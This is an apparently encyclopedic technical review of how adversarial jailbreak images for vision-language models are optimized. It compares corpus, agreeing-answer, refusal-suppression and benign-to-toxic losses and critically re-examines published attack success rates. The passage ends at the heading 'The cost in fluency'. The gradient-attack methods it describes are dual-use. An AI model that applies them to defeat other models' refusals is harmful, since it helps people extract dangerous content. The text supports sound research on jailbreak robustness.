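# Choice of optimization objective for adversarial jailbreak images in vision-language models

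## What is a jailbreak image, and why must its maker choose a target?

A jailbreak image is a picture whose pixels an attacker has adjusted, by numerical optimization, so that a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that takes images as well as text, answers requests it would otherwise refuse. The attacker submits the picture alongside a typed request, which does not need to be disguised. The idea came from research on adversarial examples, inputs built to make a neural network go wrong, which for a decade mostly meant pictures that an image classifier mislabels. In 2023 two groups applied it to chat models at about the same time: Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, and Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* Carlini, Nasr and colleagues wanted to know how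 a safety-trained model behaves in the worst case, so any input that produced the forbidden output would do.

Optimization minimizes a number, called the objective or loss. Whether the model complied is not a quantity that can be minimized using calculus, so the maker of a jailbreak image has to choose a substitute, and research groups have chosen very different ones.

### From pixels to the language model

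Most VLMs have three parts. In the notation of *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), a vision encoder $\mathcal{E}_v$ turns the image $I$ into a series of feature vectors, $X = \mathcal{E}_v(I)$. A projector $\mathcal{P}$ then maps these into the language model's embedding space, $Z = \mathcal{P}(X)$. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token (a word or piece of a word) inside the model. The language model processes $Z$ together with the text, so the image acts as a series of extra tokens. Unlike text tokens, which must come from a fixed vocabulary, these visual tokens can take a continuous range of values.

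The connecting part is often small. In LLaVA, an open VLM that many attack papers use, it is a single linear layer. Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) has the same three parts, but connects them with a two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of visual features into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model.

A few newer models have no image encoder. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 cuts the image into patches of 48×48 pixels and sends them through one matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters, while the larger Gemma 4 models use an encoder with 550 million. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes this model and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open-weight models to handle text, audio and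 images in this way. The change matters little to an attacker who uses gradients, because a matrix multiplication is as easy to differentiate as an encoder.

### Following the gradient

Every step from the pixel values to the next-token probabilities is arithmetic whose result changes gradually with its input. Anyone with white-box access, meaning the model's weights and gradients, can run the calculation backwards to find how fast and in which direction a small change to each pixel would move the loss. Carlini and colleagues did this by building a version of each model that was differentiable from the pixels to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities.

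The standard way to use those derivatives is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack on image classifiers. For a loss $L$ that the attacker wants to lower, one step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}}\big(x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big).$$

(Their own formula has a plus sign, because their attacker raises the loss on the correct label.) The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives a slope for every pixel, and the sign function keeps only whether that slope is positive or negative. Each pixel then moves by the same small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. If this takes the image outside the allowed set $\mathcal{B}$, the projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ brings it back. That set may contain only images close to a given photograph,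 so that a viewer notices little, or every valid image. The attacker repeats this step many times.

Typed text has no such slope, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Qi and colleagues minimized the same loss over images and over text on MiniGPT-4, another open VLM. The text search took about 12 times the computation and still ended at a higher loss. They also calculated that a 224×224 image, which fills 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, has about $10^{362507}$ possible settings, compared with at most $10^{128}$ for 32 words from a dictionary of ten thousand. They do not claim that images will always have the advantage, because better discrete search might narrow it.

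In some models, gradients can't pass from the output back to the image. Chameleon, a model from Meta, converts each image into 1,024 discrete tokens, and that rounding step has no usable derivative. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to approximate the rounding smoothly and took gradients through that network. With the approximation in place, their images drew harmful answers on about 70% of prompts. When they restored the real tokenizer, the rate fell to 0% for images made with one design of the network and to 47.5% for images made with another. The optimizer had partly fitted the images to the approximation. It could also fit images to an objective that stands in for compliance without making the model comply.

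### The real goal, and what blocks its gradient

Carlini and colleagues write the attacker's goal as making isToxic(Gen(X)) true: generate text from the input X, then run a detector on the text. With many requests and random sampling, the goal becomes an average:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{B}}\ \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, q)}\big[J(q, y)\big].$$

Here $q$ is a harmful request from a set $Q$, $y$ is an answer that the model samples given the image and the request, and $J$ is the judge, a rule, classifier, model or person that scores the answer 1 for success and 0 for failure. The attack success rate (ASR) that papers report is the share of test requests on which the judge counts a success. It estimates this quantity, with accuracy limited by the judge.

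Backpropagation cannot pass through the sampling step. To write an answer, the model computes probabilities, picks one token, feeds it back in and picks the next. A small change to a pixel shifts the probabilities slightly, but the chosen token either stays the same or switches to a different one. As a function of the image, the text is therefore constant nearly everywhere, with occasional jumps. The judge is another obstacle. A word list, which Carlini and colleagues used, returns only yes or no, and a human reader has no derivative. Even a judge model is differentiable only with respect to its own input embeddings, which the discrete tokens have already cut off from the image.

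Strictly speaking, the expected score does vary smoothly with the image, since it is a sum over all possible answers of probability times score. Nobody can compute that sum, but one can estimate its gradient. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, do so for attacks on text prompts, with an old identity from reinforcement learning. Carried over to images, it reads

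$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_y\big[J(q,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_y\big[J(q,y)\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x, q)\big].$$

In practice, the attacker samples a few answers, has the judge score them, and raises the likelihood of each in proportion to its score. The score is a fixed weight, so the derivative involves only the likelihood of those particular answers. This works badly at the start of an attack because a well-trained model refuses almost every time, each refusal scores zero, and the plain formula then gives no direction. Geisler and colleagues get around this partly by adding a ready-made agreeing answer to the samples, which reintroduces a hand-picked target.

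*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), also about text prompts, describes a method that by default repeatedly picks the best-scoring sampled response and optimizes towards that one alone. On AdvBench, a common list of harmful instructions, it reached an ASR of 100%, against an average of 52.5% for REINFORCE on the same budget. The two methods differ in more than the number of targets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a single target. In both methods, the gradient must pass through the likelihood of some chosen text.

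### The stand-in

The usual solution is to fix the text in advance. Given requests $q_i$ and target texts $y_i$, the attacker minimizes the negative log-likelihood

$$L(x) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, q_i) = -\sum_i \sum_t \log p(y_{i,t} \mid x, q_i, y_{i,<t}).$$

The second form follows from how these models generate text. *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) expresses the probability of a VLM's answer as the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

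The term $y_{i,<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the target, regardless of what the model itself would have written. This is called teacher forcing. The loss scores each token, in the words of Carlini and colleagues, "as if the model had correctly predicted all prior output tokens". The attacker doesn't need to sample, and can feed in the whole target, get the probability at every position from a single forward pass, and backpropagate. Judging freely generated text would take one pass per token. The drawback is that the loss scores the tenth token given the first nine target tokens, which the model may never produce at test time.

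Lowering the loss therefore may not make the attack more likely to succeed. In one text attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, Geisler and colleagues found a prompt that gave the target opening a probability above 60%, but the model still completed the answer harmlessly. They describe the loss on a fixed agreeing answer as a biased estimate of the real objective, because the REINFORCE formula reduces to it if the sampler only ever returns that answer and the judge always counts it as a success. They point out that even a perfect optimizer can fail to jailbreak the model with such a loss. The optimizer may not be the weak part. On small image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture, and the runs ended at similar losses. If VLMs behave even somewhat similarly, much of the outcome depends on the choice of target.

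Published targets fall into four families:

- A corpus target is a set of harmful sentences with no request attached, and the loss falls as the image makes those sentences likelier.
- An agreeing-answer target pairs each request with a compliant reply, either just an opening such as "Sure, here is" (an affirmative-prefix target) or a complete answer (a full-answer target).
- Refusal suppression lowers the probability of refusing words, or of an internal state that goes with refusing.
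- Embedding targets compare vectors instead of exact words, either by making the image's embedding resemble that of chosen harmful content (encoder matching) or by rewarding output close in meaning to a target text (a semantic output loss).

Some losses mix them. Rando and colleagues, for instance, tried raising an agreeing prefix and lowering a refusing one together.

### Where each loss pushes

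Two likelihood losses can act very differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose the target is a 12-token opening that agrees to a harmful request. The model would normally refuse, so the first token has probability 0.01. Given that token, the rest is boilerplate, and each of the other 11 tokens has probability 0.95. The first token contributes $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$ nats to the loss, and the others contribute about 0.05 each, or 0.56 together. The first token therefore accounts for 89% of the total of 5.17 nats.

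If a harmful sentence has 25 tokens, each with probability 0.1 given the ones before, each token contributes 2.30 nats to the sentence's negative log-probability, which totals 57.6 nats. The first token accounts for 4% of that total, the same as every other token.

A token's share of the gradient differs from its share of the loss. The derivative of $-\ln p$ with respect to the token's own logit is $p - 1$. In the agreeing opening, this derivative has a magnitude of 0.99 for the first token and 0.05 for each of the other 11, so the first token contributes about 64% of the total. In the harmful sentence, the magnitude is 0.9 for all 25 tokens. How these gradients combine at the pixels depends on the network.

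So the loss on an agreeing opening depends mostly on the one token where the model either refuses or starts to answer. Raising that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 cuts the loss from 5.17 to 1.26 nats, which leaves little to gain. The loss ignores everything after the twelfth token, so a response can open by agreeing and still end harmlessly, as Geisler and colleagues found.

Of the 25 terms in the loss on the harmful sentence, 24 concern how to continue a sentence that has already begun. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, therefore suspect that such training does little to turn a refusal into an answer. A full-answer target has the same high-loss first token, but if 200 more tokens follow at probability 0.5 each, the first token's share of the loss falls to about 3%. These points suggest where the optimization pressure goes, but experiments are needed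 to tell whether it changes anything beyond the target text.

### Reciting, continuing and complying

A low loss is consistent with at least three changes in the model's behaviour. The model may only recite the target. Carlini and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their text attacks, where a model produced the target abusive phrase and then retracted it as a joke. Or the model may produce new text similar to the target, so that an image trained on insults yields new insults whatever the user types. Or it may become generally compliant, giving useful answers to many harmful requests that the optimization did not include.

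Qi and colleagues wanted general compliance, meaning that one image would make the model obey, ideally, any harmful instruction. They reason by analogy with prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by training a prefix to its input while leaving the weights fixed. A few harmful sentences would serve as examples of a "jailbroken mode", and the model would generalize from them. They report that their image did much more than make the model repeat those sentences verbatim, and that it elicited instructions for a violent crime they did not cover. How far such a result counts as general compliance depends on the test. If the test prompt is a half-finished hateful sentence, a hateful ending counts as a success, even though a model that has only learned to produce similar text could write it. A request for specific help is a better test of general compliance, provided the judge checks that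 the answer is useful. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) include this check in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, where they look for "harmful-yet-helpful" answers.

The same authors distinguish universality from transfer, which are easy to confuse. Universality is success across requests. Strictly, this means all possible inputs, but in practice researchers call an image universal if it works on a wide range of them. Transfer is success on models that were not used in the optimization. (Rando and colleagues use "transfer" for unseen prompts as well as unseen models, so their "transfer attacks" are largely tests of universality.) General compliance requires universality and useful answers, but an image that produces it on one model may have no effect on another.

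*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets the most demanding version of the goal. The attacker sees neither the requests nor the models the image will eventually be used on, and has to train it on a surrogate model with a few request-target pairs before trying it elsewhere. Schaeffer and colleagues worked with more than 40 open VLMs and used full answers as targets. They always managed to jailbreak the models they attacked directly, and the images drew a wide range of harmful answers from those models. The same images had little or no effect on other models, unless those were closely related to the ones attacked directly.

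## Does an image trained on harmful sentences make a model comply with other requests?

An image trained on harmful sentences makes some early models comply with other requests. Later attempts to repeat this have produced conflicting results, and in one of them the model complied less often with the image than with no attack. Qi and colleagues first made the claim, and later papers rerun their corpus attack as a baseline, often calling it VAJM.

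### A loss with no request in it

Qi and colleagues collected 66 derogatory sentences $y_i$ and looked for the image that made them most likely:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid x).$$

This is the usual likelihood loss with the request $q_i$ removed. The allowed set $\mathcal{B}$ contains either every valid image or only images whose colour values each differ from those of a panda photograph by at most $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 16/255$, each value can shift by up to 16 of its 255 steps. The attacker adds a harmful request only when using the finished image.

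Twenty-one of the sentences attack a gender, 28 attack a race and 17 attack humanity as a whole. Qi and colleagues got them by asking LLaMA-1, an early language model without safety training, to say something vicious about each group, then removed repeats and harmless sentences by hand. Each sentence was originally an answer to a request, but the formula doesn't measure whether the model's output answers what the user asks. An image that made the model insult people whatever the user typed could therefore reach as low a loss as one that made it obedient.

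The researchers hoped the image would make the model comply with other requests because they saw it as analogous to prompt tuning. This analogy assumes that the image makes the harmful sentences more likely by weakening the safety training, not just by changing the tone and topic. As examples of a "jailbroken mode", the sentences show hatred much more clearly than willingness to help.

### What the human evaluation found

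The main test used the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4. Its language model, Vicuna, had learned from ChatGPT conversations to decline harmful requests. Qi and colleagues wrote 40 such requests in four categories, sampled 10 answers to each, and evaluated the answers by hand, counting an answer as a success if it contained the harmful content requested. The table gives the success rates in per cent. The last column is for adversarial text optimized on the same loss.

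| Category | Ordinary image | $\varepsilon$ = 16/255 | $\varepsilon$ = 32/255 | $\varepsilon$ = 64/255 | Unconstrained image | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attacks | 26.2 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 74.4 | 84.4 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 73.3 | 53.3 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

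The training corpus consists of identity attacks and hostility to humanity, so increased compliance in those categories is weak evidence about other requests. Disinformation and violence are a better test, and with the unconstrained image, compliance in those categories rose by 42 and 34 percentage points, respectively. Even the identity attacks went beyond the training sentences, as the model also attacked religious minorities and people with disabilities.

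The figures for hostility to humanity vary widely because they are based on so few requests. The published percentages are consistent with a split of 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests across the four categories, with hostility to humanity last, which would leave it only 30 answers. The fall from 73.3% to 53.3% would then be a difference of six answers. With the same split, the overall success rate would be about 40% for the ordinary image and 82% for the unconstrained one.

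A 40% baseline is very high for a model that is supposed to refuse. With an ordinary picture, MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests for disinformation or violence, so most of the 84% compliance rate for violence was present before the attack. The attack also had more room to raise compliance in some categories than in others. As a share of the answers that did not comply at baseline, the net gain was 83% for disinformation, 71% for identity attacks, 68% for violence and 54% for hostility to humanity. The largest gain by this measure was for disinformation, which the corpus does not cover.

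A baseline of 50% can arise in two ways. The model might always answer half of the requests and never the other half, or it might answer each request about half the time. In the second case, a slight push would overturn many of its refusals. Category averages don't distinguish these cases. Qi and colleagues present their evaluation only as a proof of concept, and note that there is no generally accepted standard for manual judging.

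Qi and colleagues also ran an automated check on 1,000 prompts from a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 9.4% of MiniGPT-4's answers with a clean image and 23.2% with the unconstrained adversarial one. Much of the increase was in harassment (5.1% to 15.6%) and hate (2.4% to 8.3%), while flags for violence rose from 8.2% to 12.2%. They stress that the filter also caught content absent from the corpus, such as self-harm instructions, but these went from none to 0.7%, or seven answers. The human evaluation is stronger evidence for compliance, because the filter doesn't check whether a harmful text answers the question and the largest increases were in the kind of text that the corpus contains.

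### The same loss with a different input

The adversarial text, which took up as many token positions as the image, raised the success rates for identity attacks and disinformation but cut the rate for violence to 24.0%, less than half the rate with no attack. Across all 40 requests, again assuming the split above, the text's success rate was about 46%, barely above the baseline.

This makes it hard to attribute the images' effect to the loss alone. The test is imperfect because the text search never got the loss as low as the image search did. But incomplete optimization should produce a smaller increase, and for violence there was a large decrease, so something about the input itself, or how it lowered the loss, must have mattered.

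The same adversarial text made MiniGPT-4 more toxic, even though it made the model less likely to help with violence. Qi and colleagues tested their attacks on 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. The text raised the share of outputs with at least one toxic attribute from 34.8% to 54.8%, as scored by the automatic tool Perspective API. The unconstrained image raised it to 66.0%. A toxicity score on its own is therefore weak evidence that an attack makes a model comply with harmful requests in general.

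In the other image attack of 2023, Carlini and colleagues optimized images so that the model would begin its reply to a harmless conversation with a particular toxic phrase. They succeeded in every case on three open VLMs, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. Their word-list judge checked only for the targeted words, so the 100% success rate shows how completely an image can control what a model writes, but not that the model would go on to answer other requests.

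Carlini and colleagues offer only individual examples of an image trained on harmful sentences making a model comply with other requests. In one, the model refused to explain how to get away with murder, but began listing steps when given an adversarial image. They call the advice rather poor and attribute this to the model's limited ability. They did not measure how one image performs across many requests.

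### Later attempts to repeat the result

The closest replication is in *Robust CLIP* (2024), which ran Qi and colleagues' attack on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and tested it with 40 of their harmful prompts. The team was working on a defence, which would look better if the attack worked well on the undefended model, so they had no reason to run the attack badly. The model gave harmful answers to 12 of the 40 prompts with a clean image, and to 24, 28 and 36 with attack images at limits $\varepsilon$ of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 respectively.

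Compliance rose at smaller limits for identity attacks than for crime. For identity attacks, the subject of most of the corpus, it rose from 4 of 11 requests to 10 at the smallest limit and to all 11 at the next. For crime, it rose from 1 of 13 to 2, then 3, and reached 9 only at the largest limit. With image encoders that the team had hardened against adversarial images, the model complied with at most 2 of the 13 crime requests even at the largest limit, while identity attacks still reached 9 or 10 of 11. The attack seems to affect requests similar to the corpus first, and unrelated requests only when it is strong. On MiniGPT-4, however, compliance with violence requests had jumped to 80% at the smallest limit, although that model was already complying half the time. The team calls its evaluation preliminary.

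In *JPS*, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025) reran the attack on three models as a baseline for their own method. They used MM-SafetyBench, with 1,680 harmful queries in 13 scenarios, and 200 requests from HarmBench, another standard test set. Besides the usual ASR, they had a reasoning model judge whether each answer gave the attacker what they asked for. The table gives both rates as percentages.

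| Model | Test set | ASR, text only | ASR, corpus attack | Intent fulfilled, text only | Intent fulfilled, corpus attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | MM-SafetyBench | 46.31 | 73.87 | 40.77 | 68.80 |
| MiniGPT-4 | HarmBench | 14.50 | 60.00 | 15.50 | 59.50 |
| Qwen2-VL | MM-SafetyBench | 39.40 | 46.61 | 37.26 | 33.15 |
| Qwen2-VL | HarmBench | 10.00 | 24.00 | 10.00 | 24.50 |
| InternVL2 | MM-SafetyBench | 36.73 | 20.54 | 35.54 | 20.54 |
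| InternVL2 | HarmBench | 6.00 | 9.00 | 6.50 | 10.50 |

The HarmBench result for MiniGPT-4 is probably the best evidence for the original claim. The attack raised the success rate from 15.5% to 59.5%, even though a rival team ran it and the judge checked for useful answers. The attack had much less effect on the two newer models, and on MM-SafetyBench it left InternVL2 well below its baseline. That baseline used no image, so some of the drop could come from adding any picture.

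*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reports the least favourable rerun, in which the image was optimized and tested on the same model, Qwen2-VL. On SafeBench, a list of harmful questions sorted by topic, the success rate was 0.95% (3 of 315 queries), compared with 18.41% (58 queries) with no attack. On MM-SafetyBench the rate was 5.42%, compared with 26.19% with no attack, and on AdvBench it was 0.38% with or without the attack.

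The same image had mixed effects on models that were not used to optimize it. Success on SafeBench rose from 14.29% to 28.89% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 46.03% to 67.62% for GLM-4.1V, but fell for two of the other three open models. Success on MM-SafetyBench fell for all five.

This team, too, ran the attack as a baseline for its own, and had little incentive to make it perform as well as possible. The paper is also unclear about the training data. It first says that the researchers followed the original protocol with the derogatory corpus, then says that all methods used SafeBench-Tiny, a small training set of harmful queries, to keep the comparison fair. The second statement may cover only the other attacks. If it also covers this one, the result does not test Qi and colleagues' corpus.

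### Why the results might differ

Early models may have had such weak safety training that almost anything could make them comply. Their baseline compliance rates suggest this, but baselines are a poor guide to how well refusals hold under attack. In Chen and colleagues' HarmBench runs, the three models started within nine points of each other, but under attack the rates were 60% for MiniGPT-4, 24% for Qwen2-VL and 9% for InternVL2, so MiniGPT-4's vulnerability was not simply due to a general tendency to comply.

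It may matter that both clear successes, on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, involve versions of Vicuna, which learned its refusals from ChatGPT transcripts. Qi and colleagues also attacked a model with more thorough safety training, a LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which was trained with human feedback as well. The attack raised the share of toxic continuations from 9.2% to 52.3%. But they report no human evaluation of the 40 requests on that model, and the result with adversarial text suggests that a toxicity score is not reliable evidence of compliance.

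Two teams got opposite results on Qwen2-VL, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. Different judges may partly explain it. For MM-SafetyBench, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with the benchmark's own protocol, while the 2026 rerun used a HarmBench classifier that counts only unambiguous instances of the requested behaviour. That could account for the gap between the baselines, 39.40% and 26.19%. But even on Chen and colleagues' stricter measure, fulfilled intent, the attacked model scored 33.15%, about six times the 5.42% in the rerun. More likely, the two images affected the model differently, because of the training text or some other detail of the optimization. Qwen2-VL was still vulnerable to images in the rerun. An image trained on another objective and paired with an instruction on how to begin the answer scored 81.59% on SafeBench, compared with 15.87% for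 the instruction alone.

The remaining explanation is that the image does only what it was optimized to do, so the model writes text like the corpus instead of answering. Kim and colleagues make a related criticism, that such images mainly make the model continue text that is already toxic. An image that replaced answers with general abuse would also remove successes the model would have produced without it. This would explain how an attack can score below its own baseline, rather than about the same as it, as an image with no effect would.

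The model should then produce harmful text that doesn't fulfill the request, and Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL on MM-SafetyBench seem to fit this. The ASR rose by seven points while the share of fulfilled requests fell by four. None of their other five comparisons shows this pattern. When InternVL2 fell below its baseline, both rates fell to exactly 20.54%, which looks more like extra refusals or harmless replies than insults.

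Insults alone probably don't explain the 0.95% success rate on SafeBench, because the HarmBench classifier is less strict in practice than its rules suggest. When Chen and colleagues gave its standard version answers that did not match the requests, it still counted 62% of them as successes. The rerun used a multimodal version, which may behave differently, but if Qwen2-VL had consistently replied with abuse, the classifier would probably have counted more than three of the 315 answers as successes. The rerun's researchers print no answers from this attack, so it is unclear whether Qwen2-VL refused, insulted someone or just described the picture.

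## Does such an image break refusal or only continue toxic text?

An image trained on harmful sentences seems to weaken refusal in some models, though the training isn't well suited to that. Kim and colleagues argue instead that such images amplify toxicity already present in the text and leave the model's safety training largely intact. They call the usual training on a harmful corpus "toxic continuation" and propose a different loss to fix it. Their results support part of this argument but count against the rest.

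### Why the corpus loss might not affect refusals

With teacher forcing, the model predicts almost every token of a hateful target sentence from text that is already hateful. Kim and colleagues argue that training may therefore optimize the image to help the model finish such sentences, but not to overturn a refusal. The user's message is also empty during training, so the model has no request to refuse.

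To see how much the preceding text matters, they gave LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another open VLM built on Vicuna, an ordinary picture instead of an adversarial one. They inserted a sentence opening from RealToxicityPrompts where the model's answer would begin, so the model continued as if it had written the opening itself. They sorted the openings into ten bands by toxicity score and counted the harmful continuations among 100 in each band. Almost none were harmful in the lowest band (scores up to 0.1), while about 20% were in the highest (0.9 and up), averaged over three automatic classifiers.

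Toxic text therefore leads these models to produce more toxic text even without an adversarial image. Kim and colleagues conclude that the adversarial image merely strengthens this tendency, but a test with only clean images can't establish that. The test doesn't measure refusal either, because a model that finishes a harmless sentence harmlessly has not refused anything. About 80% of the continuations were harmless even after the most toxic openings, so an adversarial image would still have to change the model's usual behavior to get a toxic continuation of a hateful sentence.

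### Why success on one test set may not predict success on another

Kim and colleagues also measured how closely the training corpus resembles the usual test sets. They used Detoxify, a classifier for abusive language, and called a text explicitly toxic if it scored at least 0.5 in any category. They found that 75.0% of the corpus is explicitly toxic, as are 71.4% of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, but only 1.5% of those in AdvBench. AdvBench requests are still harmful, but they use ordinary language to ask for things like bomb-making instructions.

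An image that only makes the model continue hateful text could therefore succeed on RealToxicityPrompts but fail on AdvBench, where there would be no hateful text to continue and the model would probably begin with a refusal. Qi and colleagues' adversarial text had a similarly split effect on MiniGPT-4.

If the argument is right, a corpus-trained image should outperform a clean one most on RealToxicityPrompts and only slightly on sets of plainly worded requests.

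### The benign-to-toxic loss

The proposed remedy keeps the toxic targets but puts harmless text in front of them. Let $b_1, b_2, \dots$ be the tokens of a harmless phrase and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ a series of toxic tokens with no connection to it. The benign-to-toxic loss is

$$L_{\text{b2t}}(x) = -\sum_k \log p(w_k \mid x, b_{<k}).$$

After "Humans", for example, the target is an insult, and after "Humans need", it is another insult. At that point the model's input contains only the harmless words so far, not the first insult. The targets don't form a sentence. At every position, the image has to make an insult likely in a context that gives no reason for one. Kim and colleagues argue that the image must therefore break the safety training by itself.

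They don't use this loss alone. At each step of the optimization, they apply it with probability $\tau$ and the ordinary corpus loss otherwise, so on average the image minimizes

$$\tau L_{\text{b2t}}(x) + (1-\tau) L_{\text{corpus}}(x).$$

The new term is meant to start the toxic output, and the corpus term is meant to keep it going in readable sentences. In the main experiments, at most about a fifth of the steps used the new term. The data set was small, with 71 harmless phrases, 132 toxic target words and the 66 sentences from Qi and colleagues.

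### What the two images achieved

The table gives success rates in per cent. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. "Continuation" is the image trained on the corpus loss alone, and "mixed" is the one trained on both losses. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT are two more collections of harmful requests.

| Test set | Explicitly toxic prompts | InstructBLIP, clean | InstructBLIP, continuation | InstructBLIP, mixed | LLaVA-1.5, clean | LLaVA-1.5, continuation | LLaVA-1.5, mixed |
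|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.5 | 14.3 | 48.3 | 76.4 | 9.2 | 15.9 | 47.5 |
| HarmBench | 1.5 | 22.2 | 39.3 | 68.3 | 22.3 | 28.3 | 51.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 4.0 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 68.3 | 16.0 | 25.3 | 41.3 |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5 | 34.7 | 43.9 | 53.1 | 12.0 | 20.8 | 55.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 71.4 | 24.0 | 43.6 | 56.4 | 27.9 | 53.4 | 59.2 |

The results for LLaVA-1.5 match the prediction. The continuation image scored 25.5 percentage points higher than the clean image on RealToxicityPrompts, but only 6 to 9 points higher on each of the other sets.

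On InstructBLIP, the continuation image raised scores by 34 points on AdvBench and 25 on JailbreakBench, compared with about 20 on RealToxicityPrompts. If the image could only continue toxic text, it should not have more than tripled the success rate on requests that contain almost none. In the rerun by Chen and colleagues, a corpus-trained image also made MiniGPT-4 fulfil many more HarmBench requests.

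The mixed image beat the continuation image on every test set and both models. The comparison somewhat favours the mixed image, because Kim and colleagues chose its mixing weight and stopping point using results on AdvBench and HarmBench, while the continuation image was optimized for a fixed number of steps. This probably doesn't explain the gap on LLaVA-1.5. There, the mixed image's success rate on AdvBench ranged from 39.2% to 67.3% depending on the stopping point, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 3, and even the lowest figure was well above the continuation image's 25.5%.

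### Did the models answer, or only insult people?

The new targets are toxic words rather than helpful answers, and GPT-4o, the judge, could count the first as the second. Its instructions mention only the model's response, not the request, and their examples give the top score to a sentence insulting humanity and to an ungrammatical string of violent words. An image that made the model answer every request with abuse could therefore get a high success rate without making the model comply with any of them.

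Detoxify's results on the same attacks put rough limits on how much this matters. On InstructBLIP, it flagged 7.8% of the AdvBench answers produced with the continuation image. Even if GPT-4o counted all of those as successes, at least 40.5% of the answers were successes that Detoxify did not flag, nearly three times the 14.3% total success rate with the clean image. Detoxify may have missed some mild insults, but they would have to be very common to explain this difference. The difference is hard to reconcile with the view that the image only continues toxic text.

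By the same calculation, the mixed image's higher success rate on InstructBLIP could come entirely from answers containing abusive language. Detoxify flagged 44.3% of the mixed image's AdvBench answers, so between 32.1% and 55.7% of all its answers succeeded without abusive language. For the continuation image, the range is 40.5% to 48.3%.

The mixed image has a clearer advantage on LLaVA-1.5. Detoxify flagged 12.7% of the answers given with that image, which leaves at least 34.8% that succeeded without abusive language, compared with at most 15.9% for the continuation image.

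Kim and colleagues' test of whether the attacks survive image compression supports the same conclusion. Saving the mixed image as a high-quality JPEG cut the share of AdvBench answers that Detoxify flagged on LLaVA-1.5 from 12.7% to 0.1%. Llama Guard 3 still classified 39.7% of the answers as unsafe, compared with 16.9% for the clean image. Because much of the increase in unsafe answers remained after the abusive language had almost disappeared, the image seems to have had two partly separate effects. With the continuation image, compression lowered the unsafe rate from 25.5% to 16.7%, about the level of the clean image.

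None of this shows that the answers were useful. Kim and colleagues print some transcripts with the harmful words masked, and several address the request with numbered steps or a draft message. But they chose these transcripts as examples of success, and some of the steps look too vague to help anyone.

### Does the new loss train against refusal?

Like the loss it is meant to fix, the benign-to-toxic loss never trains the image to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The user's message is still empty, and a model that has written "Humans need" would normally continue with something like "food", not an apology. The image has to make an insult likely where it would ordinarily be improbable, which may well disturb the safety training.

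It is therefore unclear why the mixed image works better. Harmless context may be the reason, as Kim and colleagues think. But an insult is also a very unlikely token after harmless text, and unlikely targets produce large gradients, so the new term may simply push the model further from its normal behaviour. Training an image to produce unrelated but harmless words after the same phrases would help distinguish these explanations. If that image also raised compliance, toxicity would not be the main cause.

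The paper tests a different target only for text. Kim and colleagues trained a text suffix for the request to make the model say "Sure" after harmless phrases. Combined with the mixed image on LLaVA-1.5, this suffix reached 69.6% on AdvBench and 58.5% on HarmBench. A standard adversarial suffix with the same image reached 61.5% and 59.5%, respectively. Harmless context therefore doesn't reliably improve an attack, at least for text suffixes added to an image that is already effective.

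### The cost in fluency

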